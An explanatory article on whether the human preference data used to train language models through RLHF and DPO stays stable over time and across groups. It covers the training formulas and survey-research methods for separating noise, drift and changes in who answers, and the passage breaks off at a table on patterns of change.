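# Do the human preferences used to train AI models stay stable over time and across groups?

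## What is preference data, and what would it mean for it to be stable?

Preference data record which of two or more answers a person chose, or how highly the person rated them. AI developers use them to train language models and to rank models against each other. The best-known training method that uses them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model so that it gives more of the answers people are likely to prefer. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, and OpenAI credited the method in its launch announcement. It is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) describes models that learn the question-and-answer format from examples, learn from preferences, and practise on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

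The preference stage mostly covers matters with no agreed correct answer, such as tone, length and how warmly to reply to someone in a panic. The preferences collected on these matters depend on who chose and when, but the standard training methods don't account for either.

### From a choice to a trained model

In February 2025 Lambert asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were passable, and neither is the correct answer. To turn such a pair into preference data, an annotator (a person who supplies preference judgments, paid or voluntary) reads both and picks one. The finished record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

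Some interfaces also record how strongly a person prefers an answer. An early one from the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. In many public datasets, an AI model now chooses between the answers because that costs far less than using people. Leading developers have not made public how they mix human and AI judgments.

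Later work builds on the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a little reading produces many records. The team then trained a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for how much people would like a given answer to a given prompt.

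Getting from choices to scores takes a formula. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person shown both answers picks $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718.

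If the first goldfish poem scores 1.7 and the second 0.6, the gap is 1.1. $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, and 1 divided by 1.33 is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that three in four readers will pick the first poem. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula depends only on the gap.

Training runs the same formula in reverse, from choices to scores. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer in a record and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

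$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A record's weight in training is near zero when the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the scores are in the wrong order. If 100 people compare the two poems and 75 pick the first, the scores settle at a gap of 1.1. At that point, each of the 75 records widens the gap with a weight of 0.25 and each of the other 25 narrows it with a weight of 0.75, so the two sides cancel (75 × 0.25 = 25 × 0.75).

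Next comes the tuning step. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the model gives. In the second, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being tuned gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model before tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the model being tuned gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.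 Without the penalty, training would push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model is accurate only for the sort of answers that annotators compared.

A shortcut came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It starts from a piece of algebra: for any scoring function $r$, the model that best meets the aim above is

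$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share it, and in the Bradley-Terry gap it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which is easier to read with a shorthand for how far training has moved an answer's probability:

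$$s(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In these terms the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(x,y_w) - \beta\, s(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records, $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over them, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. For every answer, $s$ starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more probable, and falls below zero if it becomes less probable. The loss falls as the chosen answer's $s$ rises relative to the rejected answer's. Lambert notes that in practice both answers often become less probable, with the rejected one falling further. DPO tends to perform slightly worse than full reinforcement learning, but it takes little compute and is easy to run, and developers use it widely.

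### No date and no name

Both losses take the same three inputs: $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues write of a "static dataset of comparisons". PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a documentation page for software that loads such records, lists the expected columns as "chosen" and "rejected". Data vendors deliver their work in weekly batches, so the dates must exist somewhere, and presumably the annotators' names do too, but neither loss uses them.

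*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this kind of missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its main example is the annotator's identity. It also mentions the date, since people may choose differently depending on the day of the week or the month.

The 75-to-25 split over the goldfish poems could have arisen in three ways. It could come from 100 people who each pick the first poem three times in four. It could come from two communities with settled, opposite tastes, where the one that prefers the first poem is three times as large. Or everyone may have preferred the second poem during the first quarter of the collection period and the first poem ever since. The records and the gap of 1.1 are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which one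 happened. If individuals waver, 0.75 is a fair description of them. If two communities disagree, it describes nobody, and the result depends on how many people from each the developer happened to ask. If tastes changed, it is out of date, because almost every reader today would pick the first poem.

In each case the fitted model treats the 25 minority records as chance deviations from a single underlying scale. A changed mind and a disagreement between groups both look like labelling errors. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, spell out the part about time: RLHF and DPO assume that the scores people carry in their heads do not move, so real movement in the data "appear[s] as label noise", and stale records count as much as fresh ones. (Their own version of the formula gives each score a time stamp.)

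Lambert traces the assumption to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the reward really is fixed. If a thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, the same rule will apply next year. Nothing fixes human preferences in this way, and they may shift even during a long labelling session.

The assumption that preferences are stable can still be reasonable. Preferences may change little during a six-week data contract, and some, such as the preference for an answer that addresses the question, seem unlikely to change. The assumption becomes harder to defend as the data ages. Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers would rather reuse public datasets than gather new ones. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a set of lecture slides, Lambert singles out the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly as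 where unstable preferences cause trouble.

### Four things "unstable" can mean

A preference is stable over time if the same population, shown the same two answers on two dates, splits between them in the same proportions, apart from sampling error. It is stable across groups if two groups shown the same two answers split in the same proportions. Both definitions require the answers to stay the same, but in ordinary data collection they change from year to year because developers prefer judgments of their latest model's output. A difference between two years' data is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences changed until someone has ruled out differences in the answers they judged.

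Even with the answers held fixed, people use "unstable" for four separate things.

Some variation in people's choices is response noise, meaning that it reflects no lasting change in their preferences. For example, Dana compares two lasagne recipes on Monday and picks the short one. On Thursday she picks the long one, and a week later the short one again. Her taste hasn't changed, but she likes the recipes about equally and her mood affects which she picks. Noise can also come from mistakes. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a user who liked the idea of board games for a date and asked what else to try. The answer marked as chosen kept to board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing and hiking. They attribute this to a simple mistake. They also point out that an annotator who sees two bad answers and can't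 mark both as bad has to pick more or less at random. Collecting more records will average out random errors like these, but not errors that always go in the same direction.

People also change their minds. Dana's brother used to like chatbot answers that opened with a friendly line. After a year of using a chatbot at work, he consistently picks the answer that gets to the point, and unlike his sister's, his change has lasted for months. Preference drift occurs when enough people in the same population change in this way that the population now prefers something else from the same options. Adding more old records then makes the data less representative of current preferences, because the old records outweigh the new ones.

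Overall preferences can also shift because the mix of people being asked has changed, which is called composition change. For example, a recipe website asks its visitors to choose between a twenty-minute curry and a four-hour one. In term time most visitors are students, and the quick version wins. In August the students are away, most visitors are retired cooks, and the slow version wins, though nobody has changed their mind. Writers on the subject do not always separate composition change from drift. Son and colleagues, for instance, list a change in the demographics of the people asked among the causes of a shift in preferences. The distinction may not matter to a developer who wants to please whoever is using the product this month, but it does matter to anyone asking whether people's preferences are stable, because they could mistake a change in who was asked for a change in what people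 prefer.

Finally, people can become stricter in how they use a rating without changing which option they prefer. A diner might give a restaurant's pasta four stars, then give the same dish three stars years later, after many better dinners, while still preferring that restaurant to the one across the road. The same can happen to "acceptable", "helpful" or a thumbs-up when people grow used to better chatbots.

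When a stricter standard lowers the scores of both answers equally, pairwise records don't show the change, because the gap between the answers stays the same, as it did when both poems gained ten points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Its zero point is arbitrary, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting all the scores until the answers their own contractors had written averaged zero.

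When raters become stricter, they give fewer stars and fewer thumbs-up, which is easy to mistake for a decline in the quality of what they are rating. Their pairwise choices change only if the stricter standard counts against one answer more than the other. For example, if readers stop forgiving medical advice that gives no source, an unsourced answer that used to win on charm will start to lose to a sourced one.

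## How can a real change in preferences be told apart from noise and from a change in who answers?

An ordinary preference record lacks the information needed to tell a real change in preferences from noise or a change in who answers. Depending on the question, the missing information may be a second answer from the same person, the person's group, a date, or an item that never changes. Most of the tools for this problem come from survey researchers, who had worked on it for decades before chatbots existed.

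### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a person has a settled preference between two answers but picks the wrong one with probability $e$, through a slip or a passing mood. Suppose also that slips on different occasions are independent. Two of this person's choices differ only if exactly one of them is a slip. The chance that only the first is a slip is $e(1-e)$, and the chance that only the second is a slip is the same, so

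$$P(\text{flip}) = 2e(1-e)$$

If everyone slips one time in ten ($e = 0.1$), 18% of repeated questions get two different answers even though nobody has changed their mind. This flip rate can't rise above 50%, which it reaches when people answer by tossing a coin each time.

Real change adds flips on top of these. Say that 5% of people reverse their settled preference between the two occasions. Their two choices differ unless exactly one is a slip, which happens 82% of the time. The overall flip rate becomes 0.95 × 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.82, or 21.2%. Running this backwards gives a way to measure change. If $f_{\text{short}}$ is the flip rate over a few minutes and $f_{\text{long}}$ the rate over several weeks, the share of people who have reversed is

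$$c = \frac{f_{\text{long}} - f_{\text{short}}}{1 - 2f_{\text{short}}}$$

which here is 0.032 divided by 0.64, or 5%. The design needs repeats at both gaps, as in the survey on kidney allocation by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, where the same scenarios came up twice within each session and again in later ones.

A flip rate that rises with the time between answers suggests real change but doesn't prove it. People asked again after a few minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes the short-gap rate too low and the change look too large. A bad mood can also affect both answers in one sitting and be gone by next week, so the flip rate may rise as the gap grows from minutes to days and then level off. A rise that continues for months is harder to explain this way.

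Errors may also lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who rated the same exchange ("Hello", answered with a friendly greeting) 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which looks like pure noise. But in a dataset of harm ratings, they found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than more consistent ones did. Averaging over more annotators of both kinds would not remove such a difference. Repeating questions also fails to detect a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative", because that person's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person, so nobody can check how consistent their annotators were.

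### Why a third answer helps

Suppose a person rates an answer 2 out of 5 in January and 4 in June. Two ratings aren't enough to tell whether the person has come to like the answer more or the difference is noise, but a third can help. If the change was real and lasting, the third rating should be near 4. If the person's opinion stayed the same and both ratings varied randomly around it, the best guess for the third is the average of the first two, 3.

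Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a test. Writing $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ for a person's three answers, they predict the last from the other two:

$$\mathbb{E}(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\big[\varphi\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\, y_1\big]$$

The number $\varphi$ is the weight on the more recent answer. If it is 0.5, the older answer predicts as well as the newer one, as expected if opinions are fixed and answers vary only because of noise. Values closer to 1 indicate more lasting change. The number $\beta$ measures how predictable people's answers are overall, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

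They fitted the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using answers from people interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change was either temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people than older people, and in public behaviour such as churchgoing than in private attitudes. An analyst comparing only two interviews would have mistaken much of the temporary change for lasting change.

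The test can mislead because measurement error pulls $\varphi$ towards 0.5, and a few people who change a great deal can push it up. It also misses a shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because that changes $\alpha$ but not $\varphi$. Preference drift could take this form, so an analyst should also compare the plain averages from each date.

An older method, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, uses only the correlations between the three sets of answers. Noise weakens all three correlations equally, whereas real change builds up over time and weakens the correlation between the first and last interviews most. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, give the formulas:

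$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}, \qquad \text{stability}_{12} = \frac{r_{12}}{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Stability is the correlation between people's true positions at two interviews. Suppose the same people are interviewed three times. If the correlation between each pair of interviews is 0.6, reliability is 0.6 and stability is 1, so the answers are noisy but people's positions have not changed. If the correlation between the first and last interviews is only 0.5, reliability is 0.72 and stability from one interview to the next is 0.83, so there is less noise and some real change. Neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.6 in both cases, so two interviews are not enough to tell noise from real change.

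Across 265 items from the General Social Survey, Hout and Hastings found a median reliability of 0.92 for facts and 0.66 for attitudes. About a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was therefore error. Choosing the nicer of two chatbot answers seems closer to stating an attitude than to reporting a fact, so these choices are probably not much more reliable than answers to attitude questions.

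Heise's method assumes that a person's first position affects the third only through the second. People who lose a job in a recession and later return to work break this assumption, and Hout and Hastings suspect that this distorted some of their employment figures. For one item, the formula gave a reliability of 10, although the maximum is 1. Kiley and Vaisey object that the method presupposes lasting change, which is what they wanted to test for.

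### The same people or new people

A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, while a repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. Lipps (2021) points out in *Panel surveys* that a population figure such as the unemployment rate can hold steady while many individuals move in and out of work. Preferences can behave the same way. If 100 people split evenly between two answers, and 20 then switch in each direction, the split is still 50–50. Fresh samples would show no change, but a panel would show that 40 people had changed their minds.

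Fresh samples track a population well if researchers draw them the same way each time. Kiley and Vaisey recount that in 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and that three decades later the view was so rare that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A fall like this can come from persuasion, or from older people dying and younger people taking their place. If the samples record age, researchers can estimate how much each contributed by comparing people born in the same years across samples. Earlier work on fresh samples, which Kiley and Vaisey cite, suggests that differences between generations generally matter more than persuasion. Fresh samples can't show which individuals changed their minds, or whether they later changed back.

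Panels can show whether people's preferences have changed, but they lose members over time. *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* followed people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of 1,678 who qualified in the first round, 983 answered the second and 703 answered both the second and the third. Those who returned for the second round were older than those who didn't, and less likely to work full-time. Researchers can correct for these differences because they know the leavers' ages and jobs from the first round, but they can't correct for changes of mind that happened after people left. Lipps reports that panel members who go through changes are more likely to drop out, so a panel may make people's preferences look more stable than they are.

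The other problem is practice, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. *Can I use a Panel?*, a working paper on household surveys, defines it as earlier interviews influencing later answers. Practice can improve answers as people get used to the format, or it can make people careless and their answers more extreme. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which documents an Austrian election survey, had no fresh sample to compare against, so it examined whether people who had completed more rounds (up to 23) failed more attention checks or more often ticked the same box all the way down a list.

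Taking surveys repeatedly may have only a small effect on people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* found little evidence of this effect in Pew's national panel. That is only partly reassuring for preference data, because an annotator who compares chatbot answers all day gets far more practice than a person who fills in an occasional survey.

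A rotating panel eases the problems of practice and dropout. Researchers replace part of the sample after a set number of rounds, so the panel includes both new and returning members at any time. If the two groups answer the same questions differently, practice or dropout is probably affecting the returning group's answers.

### Splitting a change into composition and changed minds

Most preference data come from a changing set of people rather than a panel or a careful series of samples, and the developer sees one pooled percentage per period. A developer who knows each person's group can still use arithmetic to separate much of the effect of changes in who answers from other changes in that percentage.

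Suppose a website asks visitors to choose between a terse answer full of code (answer A) and a long explanation (answer B). In spring, 70% of the visitors are programmers, and 80% of them prefer A. Among the other visitors, 20% prefer A. Overall support for A is 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%. By autumn, only half the visitors are programmers, and 74% of them prefer A. Support among the other visitors is still 20%, so overall support is now 0.50 × 74% + 0.50 × 20% = 47%.

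Support for A has dropped by 15 points, and a headline might announce that people have gone off terse answers. To see how much of the drop comes from each source, write $s_k$ for the share of visitors in group $k$ and $r_k$ for that group's support for A. A bar marks the average of the two dates and $\Delta$ marks the change between them:

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar r_k\, \Delta s_k}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \bar s_k\, \Delta r_k}_{\text{within groups}}$$

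Programmers' support averaged 77% and their share of visitors fell by 20 points, which lowers total support by 15.4 points. The others' support averaged 20% and their share rose by 20 points, which adds back 4 points. The change in composition therefore accounts for a fall of 11.4 points. The change within groups accounts for another 3.6 points, because programmers averaged 60% of visitors and their support fell by 6 points, while the others' support didn't change. So about three quarters of the total drop came from the change in who visited.

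The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this method in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different mixes of age, sex and race. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is a special case of a regression method that economists devised independently in the 1970s. Her version needs only the group shares and the rates within groups, so a company could publish those figures and let outsiders check the split without releasing individual answers. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas-Romo) proves a related formula for averages that change continuously over time.

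Kitagawa also had a three-part version that doesn't average the two dates. With spring as the starting point, it attributes 12 points to composition and 4.2 to changes within groups. It then subtracts 1.2 points, because programmers' share and their support fell together and the first two figures count that overlap twice. Averaging divides the overlap equally between the two parts. The choice of version matters little here, but it can matter a lot when both the shares and the preferences have changed substantially.

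The 3.6 points can be called "changed minds" only if the groups were the right ones, so "residual", Oaxaca and Sierminska's label for this part of the formula, is a safer name. Suppose the programmers include professionals, 90% of whom prefer A, and students, 50% of whom do. If professionals went from 75% of the programmers to 60%, programmers' support would fall from 80% to 74% even if nobody changed their mind. The opposite mistake can happen when people move between groups. If visitors sort themselves by political party and some switch party because their views have changed, the formula counts part of that change as a change in composition.

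An apparent change in preferences can also be due to chance. With 1,000 visitors on each date, a 6-point fall among programmers is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 visitors on each date, the same fall is less than one standard error and may be due to chance alone.

Weighting a sample to match a target population uses the same idea, since it holds the group shares fixed before anyone compares the dates.

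### Comparing each rater with their own past ratings

If each rating is linked to the person who gave it, researchers can compare people's ratings over time without guessing which groups matter. Suppose Dana gives every chatbot answer three stars and her brother gives every answer five. In January he supplies three-quarters of the ratings and the average is 4.5, but by June she supplies three-quarters and the average is 3.5. Comparing each person's January and June ratings shows that neither has become stricter.

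A fixed-effects model does this for thousands of people at once. One common form is

$$y_{ijt} = a_i + b_j + c\,t + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

where $y_{ijt}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$ in month $t$. The model gives each person a constant $a_i$ for how generous they are and each item a constant $b_j$ for how good it is. What remains is $c$, the change per month, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$, the noise. Differences between people can't affect $c$ as long as those differences stay constant, and this covers traits that nobody thought to record. For Dana and her brother, $c$ is zero.

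The estimate depends on people who return and items that are rated repeatedly, because one rating can't show whether a person's preferences have changed. Returning raters gain practice as time passes, so a falling rating might reflect either a new standard or fatigue. Newcomers' first ratings of the same items can help, since newcomers haven't had any practice on the site. Newcomers may differ from people who arrived earlier, but that weakness is separate from the practice problem, so the two comparisons are more convincing together. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses both on votes about chatbot answers.

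Finding the cause of a change also requires a comparison group. In an example from Lipps, people who lose their jobs fall two points on a ten-point wellbeing scale. People who keep their jobs fall one point over the same period, so unemployment explains only one of the two points. Likewise, a developer who thinks a redesigned rating page made people harsher would want ratings from people who still had the old page.

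### Items that never change

A fixed-effects model requires data on who gave each rating. A developer who only needs to know whether the standard has moved can instead mix some fixed items in with the new ones and track the ratings those fixed items receive.

Suppose 50 saved answers average 4.0 stars in January and 3.6 in July. The answers are the same, so the standard has risen by 0.4 stars. Over the same months, ratings of a chatbot's newest answers fall from 4.2 to 4.1. Adding back the 0.4 puts the July figure at 4.5 by January's standard, so the chatbot improved by 0.3 stars even though its ratings fell.

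This correction assumes that the standard rose equally for everything. If raters have become stricter only about medical advice without sources, their ratings of 50 saved poems won't show it. The assumption is easy to test by measuring the shift on some fixed items and checking whether correcting for it removes the trend from others, as Chen and colleagues did with AI models that had not changed. The saved items should keep both the question and the answer fixed, because if an old model is given new questions, those questions may be getting harder.

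Ratings of the saved items fall whether the old raters have become stricter or stricter raters have joined, so finding out whether people changed their minds also requires knowing who gave each rating. Correcting for the shift helps show whether a chatbot has improved in either case. But if users now need more from an answer than they did in January, the uncorrected 4.1 is a better guide to how satisfied they are than the corrected score.

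Sometimes there are no fixed items, for example when a person watches an AI agent learn a task and scores it continuously. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles drifting standards in this setting by comparing only scores that are close together in time, since the person's standard has little time to change between them. It turns ten scores in a row, covering about five seconds, into 45 pairwise comparisons, and treats scores that differ by less than 5% of the range as showing no preference. However, comparisons within these five-second windows can't show how far the standard has moved over the session.

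### Measuring the whole spread of answers

An average rating can stay the same while the ratings behind it change substantially. Suppose 20% of people call an answer bad, 60% call it fair and 20% call it good. A year later, 40% call it bad, 20% call it fair and 40% call it good. The average is the same, but many people who chose the middle rating now disagree about whether the answer is good or bad.

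The Jensen-Shannon distance detects this kind of change. It starts from the average of the two distributions, $M$, which here is 30%, 40% and 30%. It then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that limits how far RLHF moves a model, to find how far the old distribution $P$ and the new distribution $Q$ each lie from $M$:

$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)}$$

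With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. In this example the two divergences are 0.117 and 0.132, which average about 0.125. The distance is the square root of that average, or about 0.35. The same calculation works for two groups on one date, so an analyst can check whether a community's answers this year are closer to its own answers last year or to another community's answers today.

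The distance doesn't show which way preferences moved or why. It is also above zero for almost any two samples, even if the population hasn't changed. Two samples of 50 people choosing among three options will typically be about 0.1 apart by chance. To test whether 0.35 is more than chance, the analyst can shuffle the dates among the people many times, recalculate the distance each time, and count how often it is 0.35 or more. The analyst should keep each person's answers together when shuffling, because ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from ten people.

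### Testing for a sudden break

Change-point tests look for the moment when a series of figures jumps. Take ten weekly percentages for answer A: 61, 59, 60, 62, 58, 49, 51, 50, 48 and 52. The test tries every possible dividing line and compares the average before it with the average after. The largest gap, 10 points, comes after week five. Picking the largest of nine gaps will turn up some difference even in a series with no real change, so the result should be compared with the largest gap in shuffled versions of the same ten numbers. Fewer than 1 shuffle in 100 gives a gap of 10 points.

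A steady decline can look like a sudden shift in this test. The series 62, 60, 58 and so on down to 44 also has a 10-point gap between the averages of its two halves, even though it has no break. The analyst therefore needs to check whether a jump fits the data better than a sloping line does.

Sudden breaks in the figures often come from a change in procedure. Lipps notes that people give less socially desirable answers to subjective questions when a survey moves from interviewers to web forms. New instructions for annotators, a new data vendor or a redesigned page could have similar effects. When analysts know the date of such a change, they can compare the jump on that date with jumps on ordinary dates, as Chen and colleagues did for changes to a voting page. News can also change opinion overnight, so a break is mainly a reason to find out what happened that week.

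Few preference datasets hold everything these methods need, so in practice the choice depends on what the people collecting the data thought to record.

| Method | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | How much flipping is noise, and does it grow with time? | The same people and items, with both short and long gaps |
| Three-interview models | Do changes last, or do people return to their old answer? | Three well-spaced answers from each person |
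| Repeated fresh samples | Has the population's overall split changed? | New samples drawn in the same way, with the same items |
| Panel | How many individuals changed, and which ones? | The same people over time, ideally with newcomers for comparison |
| Composition split | How much of a pooled change comes from a different mix of groups? | Each group's share and its rate of support on both dates |
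| Fixed effects | Do the same people judge the same items differently over time? | Rater and item identities, dates, and raters who come back |
| Reference items | Has the standard moved across the whole pool of raters? | Unchanged items that people rate in every period |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | How far apart are two sets of answers, including their spread? | Counts of each answer to the same items, from enough people to rule out luck |
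| Change-point test | Was there a sudden jump, and when? | A dated series and a log of changes in procedure |

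## Do the same people give the same answers when asked again?

People nearly always repeat easy choices but often reverse close ones. The evidence on chatbot answers is thin because few researchers have shown the same person the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one small test in which participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

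If the other 24 comparisons were all reversals and nobody's taste had changed, the flip formula implies that people choose against their own settled preference one time in five. The true rate may be lower, because people could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer is not a reversal. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance in a sample this small, although larger studies of other choices also find that people's answers are less stable when the options are close. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences.

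### Choosing who gets a kidney

The most detailed evidence comes from people's answers to a harder question, which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Some researchers want AI systems to help with such decisions by learning from people's choices. These choices have the same form as preference data for chatbots and can be modeled with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

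Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small studies, with 19 and 52 people in the final analysis. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which were repeated every time with the patients and their details in a new order. In the larger study, people were at least 99% consistent on the three repeated pairs where almost everyone agreed. On the three that divided participants, people gave their usual answer 86–88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six.

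The best predictor of changed answers was how close together a person would score the two patients, which the researchers estimated from that person's choices. People changed their answers more when the scores were close. Mis-clicks don't explain the changes, because after each choice a window named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let people go back, which they did less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain them either, since people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair).

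Keswani and colleagues repeated the design with far more people. Of 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the results include only the 404 of those who completed at least three of the five sessions. Each patient had eight listed features, including years on the waiting list, dependents, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, one patient was ahead on seven features and the other on one. In the two hardest, each patient was ahead on four.

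The researchers scored each person on each repeated pair:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

The "usual patient" is the one the person chose more often. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs and was higher for pairs with harder trade-offs.

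Even 20% is high on this scale. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would usually pick one patient more often by luck, and that patient would count as their usual choice. Their instability would therefore average about 34% after six showings and 38% after ten, rather than 50%. So on the hardest pairs, the average participant was more than halfway from perfect consistency to guessing.

This score combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it can't separate passing wobbles from lasting change. The researchers' other measure is better suited to that. They fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 choices in each session, then had the models from two sessions predict that person's choice on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

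$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If the models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. A score of 1 means the models make identical predictions, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

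Model stability was lower when more time separated the two sessions, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12, where −1 would be a perfect decline). The paper's text wrongly calls this correlation positive and wrongly describes response stability as the share of answers that depart from the usual choice. The formula and the numbers show the opposite.

A score can fall below 1 even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 choices are too few to show exactly how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a chooser that applied the same rules every time. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser agreed on about 88% of pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of the same real person agreed on about 80%, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%.

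By these numbers, people resemble themselves on another day only slightly more than they resemble a stranger, but the six-point difference probably understates how consistent they are. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to one session at a time. Models fitted to less data agree less.

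The error from fitting a model to 60 choices should be about the same whether two sessions are two or eight days apart, so the decline over time in the larger study suggests that some people did change how they decided. Practice could also explain the decline, since the sessions furthest apart also differ most in how many kidney decisions the person had already made.

### Four patterns of change

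Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 people at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Model from session to session | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
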